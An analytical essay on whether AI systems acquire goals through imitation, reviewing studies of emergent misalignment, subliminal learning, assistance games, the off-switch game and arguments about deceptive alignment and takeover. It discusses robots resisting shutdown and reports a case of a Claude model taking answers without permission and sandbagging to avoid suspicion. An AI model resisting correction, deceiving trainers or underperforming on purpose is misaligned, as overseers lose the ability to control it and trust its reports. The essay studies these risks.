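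Gergely's infants similarly seemed to take into account that the adult's hands were busy. But the model's behavior, like the infants', has a simpler explanation. If every example includes a request for insecure code, the model can learn to produce harmful output only after such a request, so a question about boredom will not trigger it. The comparison shows that the circumstances affect what the model learns, but not that the model reasoned about the programmer's motives.

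Evidence from models' internal activity supports the character-based account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that the researchers called the "toxic persona". They identified it from the pretrained model's activity on its training text, where it was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues report that the pattern became more active in models that had turned harmful, and that the researchers could increase or suppress the harmful behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. So the model had learned to represent such characters in pretraining, and later imitation made it act like them.

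A competing explanation is that further training makes a model forget its safety training and fall back on pretrained habits. Zhang and colleagues scored the harmlessness of answers from harmful models and from their pretrained versions on sets of questions. On 320 questions designed to invite harm, all seven harmful models tested differed significantly from their pretrained versions. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation. The harmful models had therefore not simply returned to their earlier state, though some traces may have remained.

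Another result from the same team does not fit well with the idea that the models had inferred they were imitating a villain. The team trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most popular answer to each question in one version and the most unpopular in the other. The unpopular answers caused more general misbehaviour, but the popular ones caused some too. It is hard to see why imitating a helpful chemist would make a model malicious. Forgetting, or perhaps the bluntness of people on forums, would explain this better.

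Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, looking for a model that had learned a narrow set of bad financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful example. Earlier work they cite found that a network learns general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject, as we would expect from the argument from Occam's razor, since "be harmful" is a shorter description than "be harmful, but only about money".

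The training examples were all code or advice, so the spread of harmful answers to unrelated questions goes beyond treating new situations like familiar ones. But it is still not the pursuit of an outcome by new means. A model that says it wants to take over the world has taken no step towards doing so, and these experiments did not put obstacles in its way. Average harmlessness also ranged from 73 to 99 between questions, which looks more like a change of manner than a single new goal.

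### Preferences hidden in numbers

In the insecure-code experiment, a person reading the examples could at least guess that something was wrong with the programmer. Alex Cloud and his colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through data in which a reader would see nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

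1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a student model to predict the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it loves cats, a preference it picked up from the teacher's demonstrations even though they seem to have nothing to do with cats.

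Cloud's group found that the teacher and student had to start from the same underlying model for the trait to pass between them. Accidental links inside the network could explain this. According to a hypothesis that Nief and colleagues discuss, making one word more likely unavoidably makes certain unrelated words more likely too, so an instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Training the student on those numbers then changes how it responds about cats. This depends on the student having the same links as the teacher, which a different network might not have.

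Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on a common shortcut called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r is the width of the tables, so a low rank allows only simple changes. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effects weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

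The student also had to receive the same opening instruction in the test as in training. This could be Qwen's usual one, which names the model and its maker, a version that named ChatGPT, or nothing at all. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves when the teacher had loved wolves and the rank was 8, compared with 8.9 per cent before training:

| Opening instruction in training | Tested with Qwen's | Tested with none | Tested with ChatGPT's |
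|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| None | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| ChatGPT's | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

The student in the bottom row mentioned wolves nearly every time under one instruction and almost never under another. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues found that switching off the correction at a single word, "Qwen" in the opening instruction, removed most of the preference.

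The experiment supports only the claim that a model acts as if it had a preference in conditions like those of its training, whereas a person who loved wolves would still love them after being introduced by a different name. The result is also limited to later training and to a teacher whose preference came from an instruction. Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models too, but the explanation based on LoRA may not apply to them, since OpenAI does not say how its training service works. Even so, the experiment matters for Russell's argument because it shows that a learner can pick up a demonstrator's trait without inferring anything a person would recognise as a reason for the demonstrator's choices.

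### Consistent answers to 500 questions

The strongest claim that models have values of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, which gave a probability for each preference. Then they looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. For two events x and y,

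P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an event's average score, σ² measures how much the score varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer the better event 84 per cent of the time.

If a model's answers were arbitrary, no such scores would fit them. The model might prefer a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three events. The largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent of sets, and larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones. Probes like Karvonen's could also predict the scores, so the models seem to represent something like a ranking.

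Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the rankings affected anything besides the answers to these questions. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. In another test, larger models gave higher scores to situations that were likely to lead to a good result, as one would expect if they valued the situations as means to that result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

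From GPT-4o's rankings, the researchers calculated that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences had changed.

These results support the claim that models represent a ranking and answer as if they had one, but it is much less clear whether they would pursue it. A model can name a painting without having to act on the choice, and a model that is good at predicting what a particular character would say will answer consistently as that character. In the same paper, the researchers had Llama 3.3 answer as more than 30 politicians and parties, and worked out a separate set of preferences for each. A model that can produce dozens of rankings need not hold any of them, and the ranking it gives when nobody names a character may be the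 Assistant's. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the character who answers every user is the one that matters. That is a fair point about safety, but they would be conceding that the goals belong to a role.

The forced choice also hides some kinds of inconsistency. If a model always picked the first option, averaging over both orders would make it look the same as a model with no preference. The gap between GPT-4o's calculated exchange rate and what it might say when asked directly suggests that its preferences depend on how the question is asked.

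The models' rankings became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models were pretrained on much the same text. This is a hypothesis, because they did not compare models' rankings before and after later training. Companies also train their assistants to be helpful and polite in similar ways, which could produce the same convergence. The coin-flip result gives some reason to examine this later training first, since the preference in that result was absent from the pretrained model.

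### Choosing what to attempt

All these studies asked models to respond to situations that researchers had set up. People also decide for themselves what to try, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so in the same way. In its game, the player chooses one of six potions, then guesses which ingredients to add and in what order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and the recipe for one may help with another. After a short practice, each player had 144 turns of free play, followed by a surprise test on all six potions.

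The researchers compared games played by 175 people with 50 games played by each of five models. One model, Centaur, had been trained further on psychology experiments to make it behave like a person. The researchers measured the variety of each player's choices using *entropy*, which is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often.

| Player | Entropy of choices | Same potion as last turn (%) | Correct in free turns (%) | Correct in test (%) |
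|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54 | 40 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53 | 70 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93 | 87 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93 | 7 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94 | 68 | 19 |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35 | 26 | 17 |

The entropy of people's choices was equivalent to choosing about five potions equally often. They tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them, although nobody paid them to. GPT-5 typically found one recipe and made that potion repeatedly, so it had the highest success rate in the free turns but scored poorly in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list, even though it got the recipe wrong 93 per cent of the time.

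In this game, most of the models did not act as if they had the players' goals. GPT-5's play might suggest that it had a different goal, to see the message that a potion had worked, and Molinaro and colleagues compare this play to exploiting a reward. But a simple habit would also lead a model to repeat a successful action. Changing the recipe halfway through a game would help to distinguish a goal from a habit, because a player with a goal would start experimenting again.

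Claude's result depended on the wording. When the researchers renamed the potions as acrobatic moves and the ingredients as actions such as "arch" and "tuck", but kept the structure of the game the same, Claude's success in the free turns rose from 7 to 45 per cent. Such a change in wording should matter little to a learner that can reliably pursue a goal.

The researchers also told three of the models to act like the university students in the original study. GPT-5 became slightly more repetitive, with an entropy of 0.08, although the instruction should have helped if a model can play any character it has read about. Gemini, which had already been close to human variety, changed potions more often than people do. Human text may be a poor record of how people choose goals, since writers usually explain what they are trying to do and seldom list what else they might have tried. Later training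 could also be responsible, because it rewards models for completing tasks set by others. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because all five models had been through both kinds of training. Testing pretrained models on the game before they are trained as assistants would be a useful comparison.

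## Pursuing a goal for oneself or for the person who has it

A robot that has learned exactly what a person wants could still go wrong by wanting the same thing for itself. In a talk transcribed in New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell uses his own coffee as an example. A robot that sees him drinking it should conclude that he likes coffee and make him a cup in the morning, not start wanting to drink coffee itself.

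Russell calls drinking coffee an *indexical goal*, because it refers to whoever holds it. He wants coffee for himself and gains nothing if the robot drinks it. Becoming ruler of the universe is also indexical, since it matters a great deal whether a person or the robot succeeds. Painting a wall is a *common goal*, because the wall ends up painted whoever does it. People have many indexical goals, and a machine that copies these goals becomes a rival. Russell worries that the rivalry does more harm as the machine becomes more capable.

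The talk describes common goals as ones that make everybody happy, whoever achieves them. But *Safe AI*, Russell's 2023 slides, calls pursuing indexical goals "obviously very bad" and pursuing common goals "also potentially very bad".

One reason is that nobody has only one goal. A person who wants to limit climate change also wants people to stay alive and heat their homes, and accepts some compromise between these aims. In his 2024 talk, Russell mentioned a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it. A machine that had copied all of a campaigner's goals in the right proportions would reject that plan. But no campaigner can shut down every power station in an afternoon, so recordings of campaigners contain little evidence of how they would weigh such a plan. People may also disagree about a common goal, and the neighbours, for example, may have liked the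 wall as it was.

### The robot changes teams

In soccer, "that my team scores" is an indexical goal. Suppose a robot learns it from a striker who plays for the Reds. While the robot also plays for the Reds, the robot helps him. If the Blues then buy the robot, the same goal leads it to play against the striker, using what it learned about his game.

As long as the two share a team, the robot's play may not show which goal it has:

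| Goal the robot learned | Playing for the Reds | Playing for the Blues |
|---|---|---|
| That my team scores | Helps the striker | Plays against him |
| That the Reds score | Helps the striker | Shoots at the Blues' own net |
| That the striker gets what he wants | Helps the striker | Lets him score |
| That I score | Shoots when it should pass to him | Plays against him |

Before the transfer, the robot's behavior reveals its goal only if that goal is to score by itself. The other three goals fit the Reds' matches equally well, just as shooting at the east net and shooting at the opponents' net both fit the first halves.

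The Blues would want a robot whose goal is for its own team to score. Such a robot does the striker little harm, since he agreed to face opponents and the rules limit what they may do to him. A machine that had learned the goal "that I get the money" from a businessman would face fewer rules, and its rivals might never have agreed to compete with it.

### Adopting a goal and serving it

Two formulas show the difference between making coffee for Russell and drinking it. Let r(t, x) be the reward that the person's preferences assign to what happens at time t if x is in the person's place. For coffee, it is 1 when x drinks a cup and 0 otherwise. If γ is the discount factor, a robot could maximise either of these:

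| Objective | What the robot maximises |
|---|---|
| Adopting the person's goal | the expected sum over time of γᵗ r(t, robot) |
| Serving the person's goal | the expected sum over time of γᵗ r(t, person) |

If a person wants to drink coffee, a robot that adopts the goal drinks the coffee itself, while a robot that serves the goal makes coffee for the person. If the goal is a painted wall, r(t, robot) and r(t, person) are always equal, so the two objectives agree.

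If cloning gives a robot a goal at all, the robot tends to adopt it as its own, because it learns to act from the position of the person it copies. A robot that clones a coffee drinker's behavior lifts the cup toward itself. Similarly, a language model that continues a letter beginning "I want" writes as the person who wants something.

Reward inference also leads to the robot adopting the goal as its own unless an engineer intervenes. If a program infers a reward for the agent drinking coffee and then trains the robot on it, the robot becomes the agent and is rewarded for drinking coffee itself. But the reward is explicit, so the engineer can replace "the agent" with "Stuart". Sometimes this substitution makes no difference. When Abbeel and Ng's program took over the driving, avoiding collisions was still good for everyone in the car.

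An assistance game makes the robot serve the person by definition. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this version of it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered the coffee problem easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and leaving it to find out what that reward is. They thought it was harder to account for how people change their behaviour when they are trying to teach.

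### How an assistance game works

The simplest game has one person and one robot:

1. Chance determines the starting situation s and the person's preferences θ. The person knows θ, while the robot knows only how probable each possible θ is.
2. The person and the robot each choose an action, and each observes what the other does.
3. Both score R(s, a_person, a_robot; θ), which depends on the person's preferences.
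4. The situation changes, and they return to step 2.

The robot's score is the person's actual reward, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play as well as possible using only the current situation and its beliefs about θ, without storing the full history.

They give an example about office supplies. A woman makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and that the robot assumes she makes whatever she values most:

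| She makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 by making one of each, so her best demonstration differs from what she would do if nobody were watching. A coach similarly exaggerates a movement so that a beginner can see it, and a learner that simply cloned the demonstration would copy the exaggeration.

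Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences. Robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones designed to collect the most reward. But the teacher was a program, and people may be worse at predicting what a robot will infer.

### Why uncertainty favours asking

A robot with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It can therefore act as though it wanted to survive even if it did not copy that wish from people. A robot that serves a person still has this reason, since it can't do what the person wants if it is switched off.

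In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed how a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants can outweigh its incentive to avoid being switched off. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. In an invented example, the robot is considering making Russell a coffee at nine in the evening. The coffee is worth 10 if he wants it and −10 if it would only keep him awake, while switching off is worth 0.

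| Robot's confidence that he wants coffee (%) | Make it at once | Let him decide, if he never errs | Let him decide, if he errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 60 per cent confidence, making the coffee at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If Russell decides and never errs, he stops the robot whenever the coffee would do harm, so the value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. His decision is useful because it depends on what he wants, whereas a switch that turned the robot off at random would give it no reason to wait. With these values, letting him decide is better whenever he is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

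Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of letting the person decide, compared with the best the robot can do alone, is

Δ = σ²k − |μ|c

where k is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. Uncertainty and good judgement favour letting the person decide. A robot with a strong opinion and an unreliable supervisor should decide for itself. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

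This makes the robot's deference fragile. According to the New Savanna transcript, Russell said the robot gives up the option of being switched off only when it has, or believes it has, perfect knowledge of the person's preferences. A robot that is confident and wrong may therefore resist correction when it most needs it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people make mistakes, a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

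Engineers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it defer more but help less, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the robot could learn only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the off switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

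### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant work on a house together, but only the person sees the plan. Both gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

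Standard reinforcement learning failed at this because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict both the plan and the person's next action. The assistant used these predictions to simulate what might happen next before choosing what to do.

They compared it with two imitators. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident. The second started from the first and received further training to copy a skilled human assistant. These are the results with a simulated person:

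| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Imitator of builders | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Imitator of a human assistant | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants and rated their helpfulness out of five. The assistant trained in the game scored 3.1, the one trained to imitate a human assistant 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the game-trained assistant responded to corrections. When it had made the walls too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

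This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful helper in a complicated task. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the recordings of the human assistant came from only nine games, while the other assistant practised in simulation with rewards based on the true plan. An imitator trained on thousands of games might have done much better.

The comparison does not test the coffee problem either, since a finished house is a shared goal. But one of the earlier attempts with standard reinforcement learning introduced an indexical goal. To make the reward less noisy, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. This gave the assistant a reason to compete with the person, even though the plan of the house was the same. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the person from building so that it could place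 the blocks itself.

Imitation also contributed to the successful assistant, which had to be trained with a simulated person. Simulated people who built almost perfectly predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best results came from a simulated person that combined imitation of human players with planning. The assistant could then learn how people act without taking a person's place.

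### People who err, change and disagree

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) names people's mistakes as the first difficulty in inferring their goals from their behavior. An assistance game makes it easier to tell goals from errors because the robot can ask questions and the person can correct it, but the robot still needs normative assumptions to interpret the answers.

People's preferences also change, while θ, which represents them in the basic game, stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. To serve Alice, the assistant has to choose between her earlier preferences and her later ones.

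The machine may even cause the change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first has a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, so each later one has a reward of 100. Showing him five gives a total of 300, so a system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him. A system that uses his initial preferences throughout will not show him any. But if Bob starts as a believer, the same rule will keep him a believer.

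Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, including these two. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing. The rewards alone are not enough to tell which influence is bad. They could be the same if Bob hated his first few runs and then came to love running, and most people would say the system had helped him. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

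A robot that serves several people faces conflicts between their indexical goals, even if it has none of its own. When two people want the last cup of coffee, it has to compare how much each wants it. Russell lists this comparison as an open problem, along with people who have evil preferences and goods whose value to a person depends on how that person compares with others. Winning a soccer match is such a good, so a robot that served two opposing strikers could not satisfy both.

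Russell suggested in 2024 that many machines playing assistance games would not interfere with each other, though he said nobody had yet formulated or proved this properly. His suggestion is plausible if every machine serves everyone, but machines that each serve only their owner will take on their owners' rivalries, as the robot did when it joined the Blues.

### The difficulty of larger games

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game quickly becomes impractical as the game grows. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) presented the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee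 a larger share in every game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same.

That limit applies to the worst case, and many useful games may be easier. The running time is a more practical obstacle, because it grows as a power of the number of possible preferences. This may be manageable for a hundred preferences, but not for the 10⁴⁰⁰ plans in Laidlaw's game. The guarantee also lets preferences vary from round to round only if the whole sequence is fixed beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning to help someone whose preferences can respond to the interaction, as Bob's did.

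An assistant can use a language model to generate a few likely preferences instead of listing every possible one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that guesses what a user might want, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

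Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that agents built on language models do not reliably keep track of their uncertainty about what a user wants. If so, these agents lack the robot's reason for letting Russell decide about his coffee.

Language models played the users in Nguyen-Hien's tests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with simulated users may fail with real people, whose conversations are more varied. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the assistant on a different user model from the one it was given, but neither was a person. Laidlaw's study is better evidence that an assistance game can help real people, though it had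 only sixteen participants.

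## Whether imitation keeps capable AI systems human-like

Cohen and Hutter argue that a machine that only does what people would do can avoid the worst outcome, even without the reason to serve people that an assistance game would give it. In that outcome, an AI system gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever had that much control, and very few people who had it would accept extinction, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be very easy to distinguish from a person. Training pushes an imitator to be hard to distinguish from people, so a very capable imitator is unlikely to behave this way.

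A soccer robot could guarantee a win by locking the other team in its dressing room. If the robot has learned only to do what human players do, it will not try this, because no player in the recordings it learned from has tried it.

This argument applies whether or not the imitator has goals, but it requires the imitation to be good. A cloned policy's mistakes can lead it into situations where it predicts poorly. However, taking control of humanity would require a long series of well-chosen actions, which accumulated mistakes are unlikely to produce. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction has to defend every step in their account of how it would happen. They reply to six such accounts, three of which bear directly on the goals an imitator may acquire.

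### Whether perfect play is easier to learn

Like Russell's argument, David Krueger's from 2019 starts from simplicity. In Cohen and Hutter's version, "achieve X" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler concept from examples in which people happened to act optimally. When it later had to achieve X itself, it would use the best means available, which typically include taking control of everything that could help or interfere.

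Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to account for all its data. It would be strange to explain that data by saying people act like people in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few. The argument also moves from ordinary competence, which people do show, to optimal action, which no one has ever shown in the sense it needs. Some writers spend hours on their wording, for example, but they do not first take over the world to guard against failure.

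A calculation of description length supports this reply. If leaving out a striker's regular weaknesses saves 60 bits but causes wrong predictions for 5 per cent of his shots, including them gives a shorter total description after about 210 shots.

However, this works only for situations like those in the recordings. A perfect striker and a real one may differ most in situations no striker has faced. Human text likewise contains no record of a person who could have taken control of humanity at little risk, so it contains no record of anyone declining to do so. Cohen and Hutter could reply that people often decline to take smaller things they could easily seize. An imitator would then have to extend that restraint to a much larger prize, and we cannot tell from the data whether it has.

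### A planner inside the imitator

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself contain the ability to reason this way. The worry is that this inner planner will find that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its ends.

People often plan a little lazily, so simulating them does not require a planner that considers every resource in the universe. Cohen and Hutter also see a more basic mistake in the worry that such a planner would be dangerous. A planner takes a goal, a list of available actions and information about what those actions do, and it produces a plan that something else has to carry out. Suppose an imitator is predicting a person who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. Its planner works out which keys the person should press, but this only changes some values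 in a computer's memory and sends no email. The planner would be dangerous if its available actions were those changes in memory and its goal concerned the outside world, but predicting a person at a keyboard does not require giving it those inputs.

This is a good reply to the fear that the system will plan toward goals of its own. If developers connect the imitator to an email account, it will send emails, but they will serve the goals of the person it imitates.

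In an earlier argument, from 2008, Yudkowsky supposes that the inner planner has its own goal, accurate prediction. A good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, and control over the world's computers would help it predict. Cohen and Hutter answer with Occam's razor. The planner's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so a model in which they affect nothing else fits all its past results and is simpler than one in which they also affect the Earth. The planner may know a lot about the Earth, since it predicts people who live there, without treating the Earth as something it can change.

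### Good behaviour only during training

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues described *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves as its trainers want so that training will not alter its goals, then pursues those goals once training is over. A deceptively aligned imitator would contain an agent and a separate part that predicts what a person would do. The agent would output these predictions during training and replace them with its own choices once the system was in use.

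Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger's examples concern reinforcement learning. They also doubt that the agent would have the beliefs it needs: that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its current outputs change its weights, and that its later outputs will affect the world. These beliefs would not improve its predictions, so imitation gives it no reason to form them.

Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that the agent does nothing useful during training, because it only approves the predictions. Training should therefore replace it with a fixed "yes" or reuse its weights for something that improves the predictions. They compare this to a network that has learned to name the subjects of pictures and the artists in sound recordings. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gradually loses its ability to recognise the artists. They admit that this argument is not conclusive,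 because the outcome depends on how engineers design the network.

The objection about beliefs is weaker for a language model, whose training text describes the training and use of AI systems. An agent inside the model would still need some reason to apply this information to itself, and later training can supply one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from the AI company Anthropic in which a version of its model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case shows that a model can take account of how its overseers will react, but it does not refute Cohen and Hutter, because that model was not a pure imitator.

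### Human flaws in many copies

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the same resemblance to people could be dangerous. People try to stay alive and sometimes deceive others to advance their own interests. An AI system that pursues goals as people do could reproduce and amplify these tendencies. Even if it only imitated human goals and ways of thinking, it could become more capable than people, because many copies could run at once and exchange information quickly. An ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could then be a serious danger.

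A language model has also learned from swindlers and tyrants, and can continue a text in the manner of either. Cohen and Hutter consider an extreme case, in which a model writes as though its actions were part of a story about a superintelligence that conquers the world. They argue that the human author of such a story would not know how to take over the real world, so the model's output would not accomplish it either. This argument is reassuring about conquest, though less so if a model can combine what many authors know. It does not rule out fraud, because many authors understand how fraud works.

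Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote both papers, so their positions may be more compatible than their titles suggest. Much of the difference concerns scale. Everyone in Cohen and Hutter's historical argument had one body, needed sleep and depended on helpers who could refuse. Each copy of an imitator could act as some person would on every occasion, yet the copies together could do something no person could.

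Suppose one club treasurer in a hundred would embezzle money given the chance, and a million clubs install a model that imitates treasurers perfectly. At temperature 1, about ten thousand of the copies steal, the same proportion as among people. At a temperature near zero, every copy does what most treasurers would do, so none of them steals. But if most treasurers would change a date to hide a late payment, every copy does that too. A low temperature therefore removes rare vices but makes common traits universal, and wanting to stay alive is one of the most common human traits.

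The two papers also differ on who bears the burden of proof, so their claims about imitation don't by themselves settle whether to build the system. Cohen and Hutter demand rigorous arguments from anyone who predicts that imitators will cause extinction. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which requires developers to assess a severe risk of unknown likelihood before they take it.

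As an alternative, Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI*, which would learn to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, and would represent people's goals without pursuing them. Developers could use it to estimate the risk of harm from another system's proposed action, and to block the action if that risk was too high. Since a prediction can influence what it predicts, the system's answers could describe what would happen if it did not exist.

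### Going beyond what people know

In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that imitators are fairly safe but will not remain the most capable systems. He thinks imitation is one of only two ways that work in practice for a system to find the right actions when founding companies or inventing sciences. Imitation does not make a system ruthless, because the people it copies are not ruthless.

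The other is *consequentialism*, in which a system has desires about the future and searches for actions to fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way, and Byrnes thinks they make systems ruthless even when their objectives sound harmless. For example, a system whose objective is a person's happiness may drug the person, and one whose objective treats lying as bad may learn that it is bad to get caught lying.

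Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to imitation in pretraining. He therefore sees two routes to superintelligence. In the first, which he expects, language models keep relying on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, but some other kind of AI does. In the second, someone finds a way to give language models the full power of consequentialism. He argues that either route leads to ruthlessness unless researchers learn how to prevent it. If a language model went far beyond human knowledge after heavy reinforcement learning, that would count against his expectation but not against this argument, because the model would have taken the second route.

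Byrnes explains the limit on imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry with Stone Age brains. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute what they had learned from people. Similarly, a robot soccer league that ran for a thousand years and kept only the tactics that won matches might preserve little of the human game.

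One participant in the discussion below the essay replied that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language models' training, so evidence that their abilities come from pretraining may soon be out of date. Models that become consequentialists could also keep human-like goals because they started as imitators. People in the box would invent things by pursuing goals, while their social instincts kept them from being ruthless, and a good enough imitator might copy both the inventing and the instincts.

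Byrnes answered that language models can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month. He thought a model trained on the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory and the usual misunderstandings of it, but not how to create a new field. The participant still thought that language models with reinforcement learning and perhaps better memory could fill the box, but expected developers to make them ruthless by accident.

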